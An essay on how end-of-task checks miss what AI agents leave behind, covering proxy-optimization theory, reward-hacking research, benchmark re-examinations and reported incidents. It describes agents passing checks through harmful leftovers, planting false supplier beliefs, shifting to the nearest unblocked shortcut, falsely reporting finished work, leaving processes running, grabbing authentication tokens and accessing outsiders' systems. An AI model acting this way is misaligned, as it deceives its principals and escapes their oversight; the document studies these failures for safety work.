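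*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* gives the hard case, in which an agent starts and funds a hobby club whose members build petrol engines for the agent's cars for fun. When the button is pressed, the agent will probably stop paying. It is less clear whether it should disband the club, or stop the members if they carry on with their own money. The paper suggests starting from property rights, so that stopping would mean minimizing activity in the parts of the world that the agent owns. Under that rule the club could continue, which seems right, but so could the hospital's support agent, since it runs on another company's machines.

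### Contracts

A check that counts only the payments made by day 30 misses the hospital's hosting contract. Accountants have dealt with end-of-period checks like this for much longer than AI researchers have, and one case shows in detail how such checks can miss a contract.

Lehman Brothers was an American investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008. From mid-2007, the market paid particular attention to the net leverage reported in its quarterly accounts, which is roughly the firm's assets divided by its own capital. A highly leveraged firm has borrowed most of the money for its assets, so a small fall in their value can wipe it out. Lehman used a transaction called Repo 105 to reduce its reported net leverage at the end of each quarter. Valukas (2010), the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, reconstructed how it worked in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*.

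A repo is a short-term loan in which the borrower hands over securities such as bonds, receives cash, and agrees to return the cash with interest and take the securities back on a set date. A firm with assets of $200, debts of $190 and capital of $10 has a leverage of 20. Suppose it raises $20 through an ordinary repo. Because this is a loan, the securities stay on its balance sheet, and the cash and new debt bring its assets to $220 and its debts to $210. If the firm uses the cash to repay other debts, its assets return to $200, its debts to $190 and its leverage to 20.

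In a Repo 105, Lehman handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash, when the usual margin was about 2%. Because of the larger margin, it recorded the transaction as a sale. For shares the figure was $108, and the transaction was called Repo 108. Ignoring the extra margin, suppose the imaginary firm exchanges $20 of securities for $20 of cash in this way. Its assets stay at $200, and it records no new debt. It then uses the cash to repay $20 of other debts, which leaves assets of $180, debts of $170 and leverage of 18. A few days into the new quarter, it borrows $20 and buys the securities back, which returns its leverage to 20.

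Lehman did this on a very large scale. The figures from Valukas include both versions of the transaction:

| End of quarter | Removed from the balance sheet | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 30, 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 29, 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 31, 2008 | $50.38 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Differences of 1.7 to 1.9 points are large. Lehman's outside auditor had noted that the firm usually treated a change of 0.1 as material when deciding whether to reopen a closed balance sheet.

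Lehman still had to buy the securities back, and it kept receiving the interest they paid, as a borrower does in an ordinary repo. But its published accounts did not disclose that it had to repay the cash soon after the quarter closed. Valukas found no business purpose for the transactions other than to lower the reported figures. They cost more than ordinary repos, which Lehman could have arranged with the same securities and largely the same partners. In February 2008 one manager wrote "Cost is irrelevant, we need to do it" when seeking to take another $2 billion off the balance sheet.

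This case is partly a false reading, because Lehman's accounts stated that it treated all repos as loans, which was untrue. But Valukas did not decide whether recording some of them as sales broke the accounting standard, because failing to disclose the practice could be misleading either way. If Lehman's accounting did comply, the published ratio was correct under the rule and still left out a duty to find some $50 billion within days. A list of outstanding repurchase agreements would have revealed that duty.

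The relief lasted only until the securities came back, so Lehman had to repeat the transactions at the next quarter-end, and the amounts rose. The transactions concealed how much Lehman still owed, but they did not create its main difficulty, a stock of loans and property investments that it could sell only at heavy losses. Lehman's directors, the rating agencies and government regulators did not know about the practice, and told Valukas that they would have wanted to know.

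Other contracts require nothing until a particular event occurs. Some of Lehman's derivative contracts allowed its trading partners to demand more cash as security if a rating agency downgraded the firm. An internal email from June 2008 put the amount at $1.7 billion for a downgrade of one notch and $3.4 billion for two. An obligation like this can require no payment on any reporting date and then fall due when the firm is least able to pay.

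It is hard to say which part of the hospital's hosting contract is the leftover, because the records still need hosting on day 31 and the agent could not have done its job without some contract. Suppose the supplier offers a fixed 36-month contract at £4,000 a month, with no early exit, or a rolling monthly contract at £5,500. The fixed contract costs £144,000 in total, which is cheaper if the group stays for at least 27 months and more expensive if it leaves sooner. A reasonable manager could choose either, depending on the group's plans, which the agent may not know. A rule against contracts that outlast the plan would therefore prevent the agent from doing this job, but allowing all such contracts would let it sign a bad one.

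### Stored resources

Money, access keys, computing capacity, data and the weights of a trained model (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves) do nothing until someone uses them. On day 30 the unlisted account at the hospital holds prepaid credits and keys, but no alarm is open because no one is using them.

The spending limit does not help either. Suppose the move used up £150,000 and the agent put the other £50,000 into prepaid credits. The total is £200,000, the same as for a move that needed the whole budget. That total includes all the money that has left the group's bank account, without separating payments for finished work from credits that somebody can still spend.

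A resource that is harmless today can be quite dangerous over a few years. If there is a 1% chance each month that somebody finds the keys and misuses them, the chance of misuse within three years is 1 − 0.99³⁶, or about 30%. If the group found the account after a week, the keys would add almost no risk.

Leftover resources can also be dangerous in combination, even when an inspector could reasonably judge each one harmless. Perez distinguishes an AI model from the program around it. A model asked to send an email only produces text, and a program with access to the account acts on that text to send the email. A file of model weights therefore does nothing on its own, and neither does an access key or a prepaid computing credit. But if all three are in one account, anyone who gets in, including another AI agent, has most of what they need to start a working agent that the hospital group never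 approved.

Whether the hospital group can end the risk depends partly on whether people can copy the resource. Money and computing credit can be spent only once, so the group can end the risk by moving what is left. People can copy keys, data and weights without changing the original, so deleting one copy doesn't rule out others. The group can disable every copy of a key by canceling it, but it has no equivalent for patient data that someone has already copied. Perez lists orders to delete AI models among the powers that courts and agencies already have, but such an order affects only people whom the authorities can identify and who comply.

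Suppose the agent keeps a complete copy of the old records in case the new site fails. In the first weeks this is good practice. But the copy protects the hospital less as it goes out of date, while the private information in it stays sensitive for decades. The same unchanged copy is part of the job on day 30 and probably a liability a year later, and people may disagree about when it became one.

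### Altered incentives

A plan can also change what other people expect, and therefore what they do, as with the old supplier's staff cuts. Expectations can differ even when every price and asset is the same, as a small repeated game shows.

Suppose the group buys 1,000 terabytes of backup storage every month from two suppliers, Ash and Birch. Every month, each supplier quotes either £8 or £10 per terabyte without seeing the other's quote. Each terabyte costs them £4 to provide. The group buys from whoever is cheaper and splits the order equally if the quotes match. If both quote £8, each makes a profit of £2,000. If both quote £10, each makes £3,000. If only one quotes £8, it makes £4,000 and the other makes nothing.

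In a single month, £8 is the better quote for each supplier whatever the other does. But they quote every month, so each has to consider how the other will react later. We can compare two worlds on day 30. The latest quotes were £8 in both, and each supplier has the same money, machines and customers in one world as in the other. In neither world has the group committed to a supplier for the next month.

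In the first world, each supplier expects the other to quote £8 every month. Each quotes £8 too, because quoting £10 would lose it the order. The group pays £8,000 a month.

In the second world, each supplier believes that the other will quote £10 from next month, and will go back to £8 for good if anyone undercuts it. Let d be the weight that a supplier gives to next month's profit compared with this month's. If it goes along with the higher price, its profits are worth

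3,000 + 3,000d + 3,000d² + … = 3,000 / (1 − d)

If it undercuts, it makes £4,000 once and £2,000 a month afterwards, which is worth

4,000 + 2,000d / (1 − d)

The first amount is at least as large as the second whenever d is 0.5 or more. With d = 0.9, the amounts are £30,000 and £22,000, so both suppliers quote £10. The group pays £10,000 a month, an extra £72,000 over three years.

The hospital's agent could have created the second world with two phone calls. While collecting quotes, it might have told each supplier that the other was about to raise its price and would retaliate against undercutting. Even if this was false at the time, once both suppliers believe it, each does best by behaving as the other expects, which keeps confirming the belief. Neither undercuts, so neither has to retaliate, and the threat that keeps prices high never appears in later price lists.

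An inspector who compared the two worlds on day 30 would find the same prices, bank balances, contracts and running programs. Recordings of the calls would show what the agent told the suppliers, but not whether they believed it. The game is much simpler than a real market, where the group could look for a third supplier when prices rose and the suppliers might not trust an anonymous rumor. But the example needs only two companies that respond sensibly to what they expect, and repeated games often allow several stable outcomes from the same starting position.

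Lehman also worried about what asset sales would lead others to believe. It wanted to reduce its leverage by selling assets, but selling at a very low price would have suggested that the assets it kept were worth less than it claimed. Timothy Geithner, who was US Treasury Secretary when he spoke to Valukas, said such a sale would have revealed "a lot of air" in Lehman's valuations. A single sale could have damaged the firm's position without changing the assets it kept.

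Nearly every negotiation changes what somebody expects, so it is hard to say when such a change is harmful. Suppose the agent convinces both suppliers that the hospital group will leave for any cheaper offer. This is ordinary bargaining, and it may keep the price at £8 for years. But the suppliers may also decide not to train a technician on the group's system, because they would need two years of orders to recover the cost. The group would then get cheap storage and slow repairs. Whether that is a good result depends on how often the storage breaks, which nobody knows on day 30.

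### Where the leftovers sit

Leftovers often depend on each other. The support agent may need a service contract, prepaid credits and an access key, and it may stop if it loses any of them. An inspector who finds the key may find the agent by checking what uses the key. Tracing dependencies works less well with incentives, because a supplier's belief can persist without an account or a payment.

The location of a leftover also determines who can look for it. An administrator can list the scheduled tasks on machines the hospital group controls, but not on another company's. A lawyer can read a contract after learning that it exists. People can only find out about an expectation by asking about it or inferring it from behavior.

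| Kind of leftover | Where the state sits | Acts alone or needs a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Running process | In a machine, as a live program or a stored schedule | Acts alone, often at a set time |
| Created agent | In a machine, possibly another company's | Acts alone, and adapts to events |
| Contract | In a legal record | Some duties fall due on a date; others need a trigger, such as a credit downgrade |
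| Stored resource | In a machine (keys, data, weights) or a legal record (money, prepaid credits) | Needs a trigger: a person or program has to use it |
| Altered incentive | In someone's mind | Needs a trigger: that person's next decision, which may be routine |

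## Why a search for passing plans can favor harmful leftovers

An end check that overlooks leftovers does little damage if harmful leftovers are rare. Most contractors don't leave behind a script that will overwrite patient records, and an AI agent that picked its plans at random might seldom do so either. But an agent with a deadline and a budget compares plans and chooses one that passes, and this choice can make harmful leftovers much more common than chance would. The argument for this has three premises:

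- The terminal condition omits some variables that affect later harm.
- Leaving some of those variables in a bad state makes passing cheaper, faster or more certain.
- The search is strong enough to find plans that do this.

If all of this is true, the chosen plan will tend to have a harmful leftover, even if the agent neither wants the harm nor knows about it.

### Plan A and Plan B

Plan A relies on the nightly script to carry across the entries that staff still make at the old site. It passes the check on day 20 and costs £120,000. In Plan B, people look at every mismatch between the two sites, decide which version is right, and then close the old site. This takes 34 days and costs £210,000. The terminal condition allows 30 days and £200,000, so Plan B fails.

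The hospital group would probably prefer Plan B if it saw both. Plan B costs £90,000 more, but it leaves no script that will undo a doctor's correction on day 45. The check cannot detect this difference, because its four readings are the same whether or not a harmful script remains. The group also never learns that doing the job properly takes 34 days, because Plan A passed.

Simply filtering out the plans that fail the check can greatly raise the share that are harmful. Suppose an agent could propose 1,000 plans, and 100 of them leave something harmful behind. The harmful plans take shortcuts that save time and money, so 40% of them pass, compared with 5% of the 900 clean plans. That leaves 40 harmful plans and 45 clean ones, which raises the harmful share from 10% to 47%. The chance of ending up with a harmful plan is higher still if the agent then picks the cheapest one and the shortcuts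 are cheaper.

If clean plans and the others had passed equally often, the share would have stayed at 10%. If clean plans had passed more often, the check would have lowered the share. So the check's effect on the share depends on whether leaving something behind helps a plan pass.

### What the condition leaves out

Few people would claim that their list of requirements is complete, but they may disagree about how much a good list misses. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give a reason to expect the gaps to grow as agents get more tools. Each tool adds at least one possible problem, and so does each pair of tools that work together, since one may misuse the other's output. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and 40 tools make 780. If every pair works together and the hospital group can run five checks per tool, its checks cover at most 50 of 55 possible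 problems with ten tools and 200 of 820 with 40.

This is too pessimistic if most pairs hardly interact. Wang and Huang's result requires only a fixed fraction of pairs to interact, but it gives a missed calendar problem the same weight as a missed problem with a patient's medication.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study objectives that score only outcomes, as a terminal condition does. They show that, under their assumptions, such an objective must contain at least D / p bits of information about people's preferences before a very capable agent can safely maximize it. The term p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures the distance between the lowest acceptable value and roughly what the agent would achieve with an arbitrary objective.

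If the lowest acceptable value is 0.5, an arbitrary objective achieves 0.01, and p is one in a million, then D is about 2.3 and the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or only about 290 kilobytes. But Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be prohibitive. They suggest that describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the agent would need millions or billions of acceptable outcomes to choose from.

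Their basic theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. In a second version, outcomes fall into known groups whose members share a value, but the value of one group still reveals nothing about the value of another. Human preferences are more regular than either version assumes. Anyone who objects to a script that reverts allergies will also object to one that reverts dosages, and the agent could learn both from one example.

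An objective can include everything people care about and still lead to bad plans if it weights those things differently than people do. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals it serves and the satisfaction of its customers. With some weights, the agent's highest-scoring plan is to serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction completely. A terminal condition that limits future bills could fail similarly if the limit is too generous.

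### When a bad state makes passing easier

Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, warned that a system whose objective covers only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". This may be very bad if people care about one of those variables. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out conditions under which variables must take extreme values in this way.

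In the model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, and people's utility U is continuous and increases with each of them. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 represents limited resources. C is continuous and increases with each attribute, so once resources are fully used, increasing one attribute requires reducing another. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value bᵢ. People give a robot a proxy, a stand-in for U that depends on fewer than L attributes and increases with each one it includes. The robot then optimizes the proxy completely.

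If this process settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly without changing the proxy and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the state could not be the optimum.

A small example has two attributes, a and b, which share 100 units of effort:

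value = √a + √b, with a + b = 100

The proxy includes only a. At the hospital, a might be the effort put into what the check reads, and b the effort put into everything else. An even split is best for people, with a value of about 14.1. The proxy is highest at a = 100 and b = 0, where the value to people is only 10.

Wang and Huang allow for an agent that also cares to some degree about what people want. A number λ between 0 and 1 says how far the evaluation drives its behavior. In the square-root example, with equal weights, their model has the agent maximize √a + (1 − λ)√b. The first and last rows are the two extremes:

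| λ | a | b | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

Wang and Huang prove that an agent with any λ between these extremes does worse for people than the best possible split. In the table, though, an agent that puts half its weight on what people actually want loses only 0.7 of the 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem, on unlimited losses, needs two further conditions. First, for any level of utility u, the set of states that satisfy the constraint and are worth at least u must be compact. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Second, the lowest possible value of at least one omitted attribute must be low enough. Then completely optimizing the proxy leaves people with utility u or less, however low a u one picks.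 They also prove that this guarantee fails without compactness.

The square-root example doesn't meet these conditions, because b cannot go below zero and the loss stops at 4.1. A different example does:

value = −e⁻ᵃ − e⁻ᵇ, with a + b ≤ 0

Again, only a counts toward the proxy. Here b can be negative, as a hospital's finances after day 30 can be if the plan has committed it to large bills. The best state is a = b = 0, with a value of −2. Optimizing the proxy gives a value of −3.1 if b can fall to −1, −20 if it can fall to −3, and −148 if it can fall to −5. The damage depends mostly on how far the agent can lower b, the attribute the proxy omits.

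For this reason, Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the theorem is less alarming than it looks. In one of his examples, the value is x + y, resources limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ to 20, and the proxy includes only x. Optimizing the proxy leads to about x = 4.25 and y = 0, which lowers the value from 6 to 4.25 if the starting point is x = y = 3, but raises it slightly, from 4, if the starting point is x = y = 2. Neth also points out that the compactness condition excludes every utility function with a minimum, yet proxies can clearly do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

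His own condition, Actual Balance, is easier to apply. It requires that some omitted feature starts above its minimum, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start. If it holds, fully optimizing the proxy leaves people worse off than if nobody had acted. The accuracy of the hospital's records probably satisfies this condition, because the hospital would be better off not moving its records than ending up with worthless ones. The old supplier's goodwill probably doesn't, since the group might accept losing it completely to get a better system.

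All these results rely on competition for resources. If an omitted variable doesn't compete with anything the check reads, the agent has no reason to push it either way. The agent can still change it by accident. For example, the old supplier's staff lost their jobs because of the move, but their dismissal did nothing to help the agent pass.

### Finding the shortcut

A shortcut can do harm only if the search finds it, and that becomes more likely as the agent considers more plans. If one plan in 1,000 contains a harmful shortcut, an agent that considers ten plans has about a 1% chance of finding one. With 1,000 plans the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%.

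Cross and colleagues show why a high rate of agreement between people and an agent does little to prevent harm. In their example, two trains approach a junction with two switches, which have four possible settings. The agent's values match people's in three of them. In the fourth, the trains crash, and the agent rates this setting highest. With ten switches, the agent could be wrong about only one of 1,024 settings, less than 0.1%, and would still crash the trains if it always chose the setting it rated highest.

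Cross and colleagues prove only that such bad proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. They expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the training guarantee is strong. Marklund and colleagues similarly find that simple or random behavior is safe under their conditions, because causing a catastrophe takes skill.

These points make exotic shortcuts less likely, but they apply less to common ones. An agent that has learned from the work of human administrators may never think of calling two suppliers to start a rumor about prices. But Plan A is what a hurried administrator would do, so the agent doesn't need a powerful search to find it.

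A 30-day plan may still be at risk, even though, as Neth notes, the results about proxies describe the long run and don't establish how quickly things go wrong. An agent with a world model can compare thousands of plans before day 1, so the 30 days don't limit its search.

### Three patches

Once somebody notices the script in Plan A, the group adds a requirement that no script may remain on any server on its list. The search then returns a plan in which an outside service does the same copying from its own machines. So the group bars outside services from accessing the records. The hosting company has to be exempt because its machines hold the records, and in the next plan its 36-month contract requires it to keep the new records identical to the old ones. The group then forbids any contract that runs past day 30.

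| Requirement added | Cheapest plan that passes | Day | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The nightly script copies old entries over new ones | 20 | £120,000 |
| No script on listed servers | An outside service does the copying | 21 | £128,000 |
| No outside service | The hosting company does it under a 36-month contract | 23 | £141,000 |
| No contract past the horizon | The group pays for hosting by the day, and night clerks do the copying by hand | 26 | £156,000 |

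In the last plan, the agent writes a procedure for the clerks and persuades the ward managers to approve it. The clerks' wages come out of the wards' budgets, so they don't count as spending on the move. The leftover is now the clerks' habit, which is harder to find than a line in a crontab. This is an example of the nearest unblocked strategy, in which the search moves to the closest substitute after each ban.

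Marklund and colleagues note that designers can usually rule out any one failure once they identify it, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Wang and Huang compare the process to financial regulation, where firms respond to each new rule by moving their activity to areas it doesn't cover.

The patches still help. A clerk may notice that a doctor has corrected an allergy and leave the entry alone, which the script would never do. Each patch also makes the cheapest shortcut more expensive. If the group bans enough shortcuts, eventually no plan will pass within 30 days and £200,000, and the group will learn that the job needs more time or money.

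The group would still need the bans if it relaxed the limits. If it allowed 35 days and £215,000, Plan B would pass, but so would every shortcut in the table that the group hadn't yet forbidden, and all of them cost less than Plan B. The group needs limits that a clean plan can meet, and it needs the search to choose that plan over any others that pass.

### Bounded scores and ties

A serious objection to applying the theorem to a terminal condition is that the condition only passes or fails a plan. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof, the agent can always use freed resources to raise its score, but here it gains nothing by improving a plan that already passes. If the square-root example requires only that a is at least 50, the even split passes. A random passing split is worth 13.3 on average, compared with 10 for the split that maximizes a.

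In practice, though, nobody can be certain that a plan will pass, so an agent that maximizes the probability of passing can always try to raise it further. In a version of the cauldron thought experiment with a pass/fail score, the agent still builds extra agents to keep refilling the cauldron, because this raises its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. At the hospital, a second copying script and a reserve of prepaid credits might serve the same purpose, and both would remain after day 30.

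Davidad's answer is to cap the score at a reasonable probability, such as 98%, so that an agent gains nothing from extra certainty. For example, a Plan C could reconcile only the records of current patients and archive the rest before closing the old site. It would take 29 days and cost £195,000, leaving one day to spare and a 98.5% probability of passing. Plan A has ten days to spare and a 99.6% probability of passing. The agent would choose Plan A without the cap, but with it both plans score 98% and tie.

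The result then depends on how the agent breaks the tie. If it prefers the cheaper or faster plan, as most people would tell it to, it chooses Plan A again. If it takes the first plan it found, its choice depends on the search order. Davidad also wants the score to penalize changes to the world relative to what would have happened without the AI, which could favor Plan C.

Marklund and colleagues' theorem applies even though they break ties with a fixed list of possible results that has nothing to do with what people want. It also covers pass/fail objectives, which usually contain very little information about people's preferences. The average of 13.3 in the square-root example doesn't contradict the theorem, because the two cases make different assumptions about the typical passing plan. In the square-root example, most passing plans are fairly good, so an arbitrary one will do. Marklund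 and colleagues assume that almost every outcome a capable agent could bring about is bad, so an arbitrary passing outcome is probably bad too. For a real check, it would help to know what most passing plans look like. In the example with 1,000 plans, 47% of the passing plans were harmful.

Another way to relieve the pressure is to limit the search. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-scoring fraction q of plans instead of taking the best one. If one ordinary plan in 1,000 contains a harmful shortcut and q is 1%, at most 10% of the top group can contain it. Raising q to 10% lowers that limit to 1%, but the agent will usually choose a less effective plan. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, some limited amount of optimization does better than none. But a quantilizer gives little protection when the shortcut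 is common. If 10% of ordinary plans contain it, every plan in the top 10% might contain it.

### Indifference after day 30

An agent with davidad's shutdown timer has no motive to create some kinds of leftovers, such as a hidden account for use on day 60 or a support agent hired to continue its work.

The nightly script is different because it was useful before day 30. For it to keep running, the agent only has to be unwilling to spend anything on stopping it safely, which here would mean something like Plan C and another £75,000. The agent doesn't have to want the script to continue. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) makes the general point that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment may express indifference to the rest.

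An agent that maximizes its probability of passing the check can have reason to skip even quick, low-risk cleanup. Canceling the old access keys might take ten minutes, with a one in 1,000 chance of breaking something before the check, so the agent would leave them alone.

Still, the objection helps narrow down what to look for. If training has worked and the agent doesn't care about anything after the horizon, its leftovers will be things that helped it pass, or by-products of those things. It will have had no reason to hide them from an inspector who arrives on day 31, unless hiding them also helped it on day 30. An agent with longer-term aims could leave things behind that a search for passing plans would never favor.

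### Omissions that don't matter

Most of what a terminal condition leaves out is unimportant, such as the order in which the agent copied the records or the names of its temporary folders. Other omitted variables matter a little but decay on their own, like x2 with a factor of 0.8.

An agent can even drive a useful variable to its minimum without doing harm. In another of Neth's examples, the value to people is x + 2y, resources limit x + y to 5, and the proxy includes only y. Each unit of x the agent gives up adds a unit of y, worth twice as much, so the plan that maximizes the proxy is also best for people. Omitting a variable from the proxy is harmless when people would have made the same trade.

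But the search selects changes to omitted variables that help a plan pass, and these variables are often money, staff time, access to records or other people's patience. People tend to care about such things because they are useful for many purposes, which is also why the agent finds them useful. There are exceptions, such as spare disk space, which the agent can use up for a week without anyone minding.

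*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* adds that side effects are probably negative on average, because they tend to disturb an existing state of the world that may already reflect what people want. For example, the old supplier had staff who knew the hospital's system because the hospital group had paid for them. But this is only a tendency, and *Be Considerate* (2021) discusses the observation that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. If the hospital's agent wrote a small program to warn staff about unreadable records, and it kept running after day 30, the group would probably be glad to have it.

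## What current AI agents leave behind

If the argument about searching for passing plans is right, agents that work under end checks should already be leaving behind things the checks don't cover. We can test this on a lot of material, because most tests of AI agents are end checks. The agent gets a task and some tools, and a program scores the state of the files or records when the agent stops.

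### How a test decides that an agent succeeded

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring them. In the 2024 benchmark τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer of a shop or an airline and changes orders or bookings in a database. A program then compares the final database with a reference copy. Coding benchmarks usually run tests on the files the agent leaves.

Comparing a whole database catches more than the hospital group's four readings would. If the agent pays a refund that nobody asked for, the database differs from the reference and the run fails. AppWorld, also from 2024, simulates everyday apps for email, payments and music. Its tests check that the required changes happened and that no unexpected ones did, so an agent that pays back a friend but also deletes some emails fails. But the tests cover only the simulated apps, so a program still running on the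 test machine would not count as a change.

τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, keeps the same approach. According to *Willful Disobedience* (2026), its score depends on the final database and the agent's final message. An agent can skip a required confirmation, or never verify its own work, and still get full marks.

Some newer benchmarks add a second score for what happened on the way. In *AutoOntologyBench* (2026), an agent might have to repair a group of cloud settings until a rule-checking program accepts them. Let S be 1 if the final state passes and 0 if it doesn't, and let ν be the number of forbidden actions that took effect. The second score is

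Sᵛ = S if ν = 0, and 0 otherwise

ν does not count forbidden requests that the system blocks, because they change nothing. The gap between the two averages is the share of runs that pass by breaking a rule. But ν counts only violations of written policies, so the two scores can differ only on tasks with a written policy.

Another approach is to read the logs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) draws on a close reading of hundreds of them. In some, web agents ignored policies about when to ask the user for input, and in others, models refused a task and got the same score as models that tried and failed.

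### Broken rules behind a passing score

The largest of these re-examinations is *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of patients. Agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs. In 254 of those 921 (28%), they also broke at least one procedural rule, for example by acting before they had the necessary evidence.

The share of runs that reached every outcome but broke a rule along the way varied a lot between models. Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic, reached every outcome most often, in 81.6% of its runs, but it broke a rule in 36% of those. That left about 52% of its runs with every outcome reached and no rule broken. For GPT-5.6 Terra, from OpenAI, only 14% of the runs that reached every outcome broke a rule. Ranking models by outcomes alone therefore overrates some of them. Kimi K3 ranked fourth on outcomes but dropped to a tie for seventh once the rules also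 counted.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) defines "corrupt success" as reaching a correct final state through violations. Its stricter score also requires the agent to follow the user's intent and answer the user's question. GPT-5 had a corrupt success rate of about 27%, and no model reliably completed tasks with full compliance more than 24% of the time.

*Willful Disobedience* found a procedural violation in 48 (83%) of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, got a perfect score on τ²-bench. This is the most dramatic number here but probably the least informative, because many of the violations were formal. The model often sent the customer a message and used a tool in the same turn, which the rules forbid. In other cases, it did arithmetic itself when it should have used the calculator, such as correctly adding $248 and $259 to get $507.

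None of these percentages measures how often agents leave something behind. An agent that skips the calculator leaves nothing behind if the sum is right. If an agent passes on a patient's information without consent, however, the recipient still has it after the agent stops. In *BABA-Bench*, 82% of the permission incidents across all runs involved consent.

### People who think the work is done

Some failures leave the records unchanged. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), the most common of these was a false claim that the agent had made a change. Every model tested made such claims, which appeared in 290 of the 918 runs with a violation. A customer or colleague then believes that the work is done, and that belief remains in their mind, like the suppliers' expectations about each other's prices.

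A comparison with a reference database would catch many of these cases, because the promised change would be missing. It would not catch an agent that correctly leaves an invalid refund unpaid but tells the customer the money is on its way. The database would match the reference, but the customer may already have spent money counting on the refund.

Teams whose agents work for different organizations have a similar problem. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) found that false claims about availability and contradictory records across organizations leave the final score unchanged. The scoring covers the finished documents, and longer ones tend to score higher regardless of how the other agents behaved.

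The percentages also depend on the graders' decisions. After a first version of the enterprise results, new grading rulings changed the grades of 33 runs and raised Claude Opus 5.5's violation rate from 17% to 22%. Counting its refusals to start one task as violations would raise the rate to 24%. A model can also look safe by doing little, as Nova Pro did in 64 runs that had no violations but did not complete the task.

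### Programs that outlive the run

Coding agents run programs on real computers, so what is still running can be checked directly. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, three widely used coding agents. Each agent gives its background tasks a number, but the number refers to a wrapper around the program, not the program itself. An agent can therefore report that it has stopped a task while the program keeps running. The major systems now also have documented features for scheduling programs, so an agent can use ordinary product functions to set up something like the hospital's nightly script. The paper tested whether protections hold, so it does not show how often failures occur in everyday use.

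How much an agent leaves behind can depend on the software that launches it. *MemMux* (2026) compared three ways of shutting down groups of agents that had each started a child process. Ending only the agents' own processes left every child still running ten seconds later, and with ten agents, those children held 303 mebibytes of memory. The terminal manager tmux and the MemMux launcher left no stray processes at any group size.

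The MemMux launcher can also flag a process that has broken away from the agent that started it, but only if the launcher saw the process before it broke away. Otherwise the launcher won't detect it, however long it runs.

Similar faults can occur on a much larger scale. *Sandman* (2026) describes a service that creates temporary isolated computing environments in which AI agents train. In a stress test, jobs created 13,516 environments and the service deleted 7,612. Even allowing for those that might still have been in use, at least 4,181 surplus environments remained near the end of the job. When a job canceled a request for a new environment, the cancellation skipped the cleanup code and prompted duplicate requests. After the engineers tied cleanup to each environment's owner, a production scale-up left no surplus environments behind, although other conditions had also changed.

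Software faults caused these leftovers, not decisions by a model. Most do little more than waste memory or money. They are still the clearest evidence that cleanup can work, and in both cases the software around the agent removed them.

### What the laboratories have reported

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by the independent evaluator METR, includes 21 incidents from recent Anthropic system cards, the documents AI companies publish about a model's abilities and risks. Thirteen of these incidents involve Claude Mythos Preview. METR selected incidents with enough detail to describe, so the list shows what can happen but not how often. A company may have more incidents on the list because it publishes more, not because its models behave worse.

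Some of the reported behavior could easily leave something behind. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 had in rare cases sent unauthorized emails to complete tasks, and had aggressively acquired authentication tokens during internal use. A token is a digital key that works until it expires or someone cancels it, even if the agent needed it only briefly.

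*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of third-party notes on the Mythos Preview system card, lists rates from Anthropic's monitoring. Models got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions and transferred data without authorization in fewer than 0.0002%. A completion is one response from the model, and a long task can involve hundreds, so the share of affected tasks could be much higher. If models got around a restriction in 0.01% of completions, and completions were independent, a task with 500 completions would have about a 5% chance of including at least one case.

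Serious incidents have happened mainly in cybersecurity tests. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A check on whether the model had retrieved the right data would not reveal these actions.

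Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems. After identifying these cases, the company's researchers scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. They found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is good evidence that severe break-ins are rare in Anthropic's records, most of which come from settings unlike the institute's test. It is weaker evidence about what agents leave behind, because a search for internet access would miss a script that an agent left on one of the company's own machines.

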